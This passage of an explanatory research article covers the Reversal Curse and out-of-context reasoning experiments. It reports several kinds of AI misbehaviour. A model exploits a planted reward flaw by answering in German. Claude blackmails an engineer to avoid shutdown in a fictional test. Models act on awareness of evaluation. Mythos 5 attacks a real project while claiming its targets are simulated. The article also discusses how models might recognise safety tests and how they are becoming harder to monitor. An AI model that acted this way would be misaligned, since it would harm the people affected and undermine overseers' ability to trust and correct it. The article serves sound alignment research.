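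The gains were much smaller when the group used the method in pretraining and tested real celebrities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters named the child of a given parent 3.6% of the time, up from 0.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. Reverse training also slightly lowered the average score on standard benchmarks, because half of that computation went on reversed text. The score was 48.8% with random segments, against 49.4% for the standard model. Reverse training does better than standard training when fresh text is scarce, since a standard model that saw the same documents only once scored 47.5%.

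### Masked and diffusion training

Masked models are trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. When training hides the name in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, which next-token training on that sentence never requires. A masked diffusion model also generates text this way, starting with every word hidden and filling them in over several steps.

As Jeon and colleagues point out, this does not fully explain why such models can reverse facts. The model has learned to fill a gap to the left of B, but in the reversed question the gap is to the right. They trace the transfer to the way many current models handle position. In these models, B contributes $\alpha Y_{A,B}$ to the score for A, where only $\alpha$, the attention from the gap to B, depends on position. Masked training raises $Y_{A,B}$, the weight that next-token training leaves unchanged, and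 this can also raise the score for A in the reversed question.

Experiments that varied how a one-layer model handles position supported this account. In texts of ten tokens, accuracy in the reverse direction was 11.5% when position affected what B contributed as well as attention. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding, a common method that affects only attention, and 99.8% with a method that only adds a distance term to the attention scores.

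Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned full-sized models on facts stated in one order. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, scored 44% to 48% on reversed parent-child questions and 81.5% on a set of general facts. Three next-token models scored between 0% and 16% on reversed questions across all the datasets.

Masking can also help an ordinary next-token model. In masked fine-tuning, each training example consists of a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence, and only the complete sentence counts towards the loss. The model still predicts from left to right, but when it has to produce A it may already have seen B in the copy. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this method with a masked model on several datasets, where standard next-token training scored near 0% on reversed facts:

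| Dataset | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | A never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the nonsense words and the celebrities, the masked model was BERT-Large and the other was Gemma-3 4B, so the difference between the two methods may partly reflect the models. The last column shows more clearly that reversal depends on practice in predicting A from B. When training never hid A, reversal failed completely, even though the model could still use words on both sides of a gap.

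Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether a model that passes the test has learned one fact or two. They compared the network's internal states when it completed a fact forwards and in reverse. If the model stored a single fact readable in either direction, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A regular transformation might still have linked them, so the group trained a linear classifier to identify the step from a fact to its reverse. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish this step from one to an unrelated fact. In the masked model, it confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity.

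The group concludes that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. The distance comparison is a demanding test, because the two states lead to different answers and would differ somewhat anyway. The classifier could also have missed a non-linear link. But the conclusion agrees with the one-layer theory, in which $Y_{B,A}$ and $Y_{A,B}$ are separate weights and masked training teaches both. This evidence suggests that masking avoids the curse by training the reverse direction, and that the model still does not infer one direction from the other.

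### The effect in current models

No one appears to have published a test of the Reversal Curse on the strongest models of 2026 as released. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still illustrates the effect with GPT-4's 2023 answers about Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Repeating that question now would prove little, because the two names now appear in both orders in papers about the curse.

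Berglund and colleagues note that ordinary training data can hide the effect in the same way. It is easier to see with rare facts and with texts that have a fixed order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the American national anthem. It gave the wrong line, although it could recite the two lines in order.

Newer models still fail to reverse facts after fine-tuning on one order. Jeon and colleagues tested next-token models including Qwen-3.5 4B, a small model built for reasoning. It scored 81% to 100% in the trained direction and 0% to 3% in reverse. However, the test capped answers at 32 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning.

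Written reasoning can hide the effect by turning a reversed question into a series of forward ones. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the text in the training data. Most facts have no such index, so a model has to guess candidates and check each one in the direction it learned.

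Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model reasoned well about facts it could connect through several forward steps, and on syllogisms it came close to a model with the whole training set in its context. On pure reversals, which forward steps can't connect, it did clearly better than without written reasoning but still much worse than the model with the training set in context, because it often misjudged whether a guess was right. Its fine-tuning had also included practice at producing random names from the dataset, which gave it some help in guessing the invented celebrities.

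## Acting on facts seen only in training: the chatbot experiments and AI alignment

*Taken out of context* examines what a model can do with a fact from its training data, whereas the Reversal Curse concerns what a model fails to infer from one. Berglund and colleagues asked whether a model could pass a test after training on a description of the test, with no examples. As stand-ins for safety tests, they used simple language tasks and assigned each one to an invented chatbot.

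### The Pangolin experiments

The seven chatbots have animal names and one task each. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, then gave them prompts containing a chatbot's name and a question for it, such as "What's the weather like?" The prompt for Pangolin didn't mention German, and no training document contained an example of Pangolin's answers. The model had to recall the description and act on it without writing out any reasoning.

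At first this failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The group attributes the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. More training didn't help, since the model scored higher after one pass over the data than after five.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked that none contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%, and then to 37% when they added three more chatbots with both descriptions and 50 worked examples each. One of these chatbots is described as answering in French, and its examples show it doing so. A model can learn from such cases that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour. With worked examples but no paraphrases, accuracy was no better than the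 untrained model's.

With paraphrases and worked examples, accuracy also grew with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 37% for the largest. But the averages depend heavily on a few tasks:

| Chatbot and task | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: repeat a fixed phrase | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Raccoon: give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 31% |
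| Aardvark: give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Narwhal: judge whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo: pick out the name in a text | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangolin: answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With this prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored zero on two tasks, including the paper's main example, answering in German. Its score on Narwhal's task isn't evidence of success either, because someone who knew the task and guessed each answer would be right half the time.

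A reader on LessWrong argued that the small models were only associating words, since "Quokka" and the fixed phrase appear together throughout the training data. The authors replied that they had repeated the experiment with different tasks and without the fixed phrase, and the second-smallest GPT-3 again did better than the smallest. They agreed that the results vary a lot by task. Aardvark's score is better evidence that the largest model does more than associate words. The right answer differs by country, and the descriptions of Aardvark contain no calling codes, so the model must have combined the description with what it already knew.

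Even the smallest models could learn to recall a chatbot's description when asked for it, so they failed mainly at acting on it. Small models also did worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of the improvement with size does not come from better out-of-context reasoning. The effect did not require a training set made up only of chatbot descriptions, since accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers diluted the set until 80% of it was ordinary web text.

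In the two-hop version, the prompt replaced the chatbot's name with an alias, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". Separate training documents linked the alias to Pangolin but never mentioned German. The best score in the table was 9%, from Llama-13B. Most scores were close to zero, but on the German task GPT-3 models answered most questions correctly with one wording of the prompt. The table shows zero for this task, so the result depends heavily on the wording. Berglund and his coauthors argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the correct answers, which is plausible if the models did not also answer in German when given the other chatbots' aliases.

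Real training data also contain false claims about AI systems. To imitate this, the group attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news sources and gave evidence of the true task for 40 of them. For the other 20, the model matched the more reliable source 92% of the time when that source had been right for 75% of the 40 chatbots, and at least 98% of the time when it had been right for 90% or more. This test only required the model to recall the task. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

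### The reward experiment

The third experiment added reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever replies earn a high reward. The researchers asked Llama-7B, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. They scored each reply $y$ with

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y),$$

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and $\text{is\_german}(y)$ is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The German bonus is a deliberate flaw in the reward. A model that only writes better and better reviews in English will never find it.

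Before this stage, the treatment model had been fine-tuned as in the Pangolin experiments. The control model had been fine-tuned on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than a tenth of the total. Over 50 runs of each, the control model learned to write very positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The treatment model was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. The German bonus accounts for about 8.8 of that, leaving less than 0.4 for sentiment, so the model was largely failing at the intended goal.

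The probable explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. In the earlier experiment, Llama-7B answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. If it did so about as often here, those replies would have earned the bonus from the start, and training would have quickly made them more common. The control model never replied in German, so training had no such replies to strengthen.

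The experiment therefore shows that a few training documents can determine which flaw in a reward a model exploits, but not that a model can work out how to exploit one. The descriptions of Pangolin didn't mention rewards, and the model didn't need to know it was being scored. It followed a description of behaviour that the researchers had set the reward to favour. They worry about a model that would read about how graders score answers, infer what they reward, and write its answers accordingly. Berglund and colleagues make a similar comparison and add that real documents about a test would be rare in pretraining data, incomplete and sometimes wrong.

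### Imitating a chatbot and knowing oneself

Another objection on LessWrong was that the experiments measure how well a model learns about a character and then plays it. This requires no sense of self, and is different from a model believing that it is the character or applying the facts to itself. The authors agreed, saying that they were testing out-of-context reasoning rather than situational awareness, and that having one model play seven chatbots would have made no sense as a test of its sense of self. They had built the paper around situational awareness because it motivated the project, and accepted that this might confuse people who only skimmed it.

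The objection is right about what the experiments measure, but it matters less for deployed assistants, because developers often tell them their names. If a model acts on what it has read about "Pangolin" when it has to answer as Pangolin, it may also act on what it has read about its own product name, whether or not it has any deeper self-knowledge.

The authors also speculate about how pretraining could teach a model that it is a language model. Suppose developers remove any document that shares 2,000 consecutive tokens with another, and the training data includes their description of this rule in a paper. When a text has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model that knew it was training on that dataset could use the rule to predict slightly better, so training might reward that knowledge. The authors concede that a model might pick up the pattern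 from many examples first.

### How this fits with the Reversal Curse

The same group found in the same month that models can act on facts from training and that they cannot reverse them. These findings are compatible because the main chatbot experiments hardly require reversal. The prompt contains the name "Pangolin", and the model has to get from the name to the description, which is the order of a sentence like "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German". The paraphrases also vary the order, and some, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", put the description first.

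The two-hop version requires the model to get from a description to a name, since it has to identify Pangolin from the alias. But the training documents could supply that order too. In both examples the paper prints, the context window comes before the name. Nobody has established exactly why paraphrases help. Berglund and colleagues mention the Reversal Curse as a reason to shuffle the order of items in training data, but varied order can't be the whole explanation. In Experiment 1 of *The Reversal Curse*, the paraphrases kept to one order, and the models still learned the facts in that order.

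Together, the two papers suggest a limit on how well models can recognise tests, although neither states it. A paper about a safety test will often name the test and then describe its items, but a model taking the test sees an item without the name. To recall the paper, the model has to get from the description to the name, which is the direction that can fail. *Taken out of context* mentions that, by contrast, a model could easily retrieve the rest if the prompt named the paper the test came from.

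This is an inference, and relying on it as a safeguard would be unwise. Well-known tests appear in many documents, in both orders. If a text describes the items before the scoring, a model trained on it can learn to go from the items to the scoring without using the test's name. A model that can write out its reasoning can also list the tests it knows and compare each with the item it was given. It may not even need to identify the test if the item looks artificial.

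### Inferring what no document states

One reader of *Taken out of context* suggested removing text about alignment and its tests from pretraining data. The authors saw two problems. Developers may want models to help with alignment research, and a filter would probably remove 99% or 99.9% of the material rather than all of it. Later work suggests that even if a fact is removed, a model may be able to reconstruct it from indirect evidence.

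Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document included this fact, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked what city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a typical food of the place, it assigned 57% probability to the right answer if the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when it had up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and did not write out its reasoning, so the fine-tuned model probably had not worked out the city at test time from a few remembered distances. Evans suggests that in cases like this some of the reasoning happens during training,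 as the model finds a compact way to store the data.

In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as $x + 14$, each labelled only with a random string of letters. It could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, and could also find the input for a given output, although training had always put the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this isn't an exception to the Reversal Curse, because the model has learned a simple rule rather than an arbitrary link between two new names, and it learned to invert such rules in pretraining. They also found that performance was unreliable and varied with the prompt. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two.

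A model can also draw conclusions about itself in this way, which partly answers the persona objection. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose the riskier option in financial decisions, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as risk-loving.

The conclusions can be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination*, fine-tuned five models of seven to nine billion parameters on invented people. For every person the data gave one fact, such as a home city, and for a fifth of them also a second fact that went with it, such as a language. The test was whether the model would supply the second fact for everyone else. The researchers ranked the right answer among ten candidates by probability, with 0 as the top rank:

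| Link between the two facts | Average rank of the right answer, by model |
|---|---|
| Real (people in Paris speak French) | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Invented (a city with the wrong language, a sport with a kind of music, and so on) | 0.15 to 4.55 |

A model that knew only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2. Of the 20 results for invented links, 17 were better than that, so the models usually learned these links too, though less well than the real one. Huang and colleagues call this hallucination and trace it to the same mechanism as correct generalisation, gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with a small nuclear norm, which also underlies the Identity Bridge. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for some of these cases, because if everyone in the data who lives in Paris also programs in Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next Parisian does too. But the finding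 matters for the argument about safety tests, because a model that infers its situation from scattered documents may get it wrong.

### Documents as a method of alignment

If descriptions in training data can change how a model acts, developers can use them to shape its behavior. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that Claude and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not written to address blackmail or the other test scenarios. Training on a large set of such documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefits of training on documents about the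 constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

These results support the central idea of *Taken out of context*, that a model can act on statements it saw in training, in a much more realistic setting. They don't measure quite the same thing, because the models could reason at length before acting in the blackmail test, and a story about a well-behaved AI partly demonstrates good behaviour as well as describing it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of documents more cleanly. They trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave, and then gave both the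 same alignment fine-tuning. The two models could end up with different values.

The persona problem remains, since a model can evidently learn a good deal about a character without fully treating that character as itself. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the test scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

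### Test awareness in 2026

The chatbot experiments did not measure whether a model could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic now tries to measure this in its own models by examining their internal states as well as their words. This method comes closer to the concern of 2023, because it can detect awareness that the model never writes down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures showing that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

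The 43% isn't comparable to the 17% or 9% from the chatbot experiments. The 2023 tests allowed no written reasoning and measured whether a model could act on particular documents from its training. A model that treats a situation as a test may be responding to clues in the prompt, and may never have read about that test. Suspecting a test is also weaker than recognising one. A model that suspected a test in every conversation, and acted on the suspicion, would score 100% without being able to tell testing from real use, an ability that the second condition for situational awareness requires.

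During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It was right that it was being tested but wrong about how far the test extended.

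How a suspicion changes the model's behaviour matters most for safety. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

The 2023 tests did not let models reason in writing, because overseers can read written reasoning. That protection may be weakening. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. Written reasoning can also mislead the people who read it, as it did when Mythos 5 argued that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
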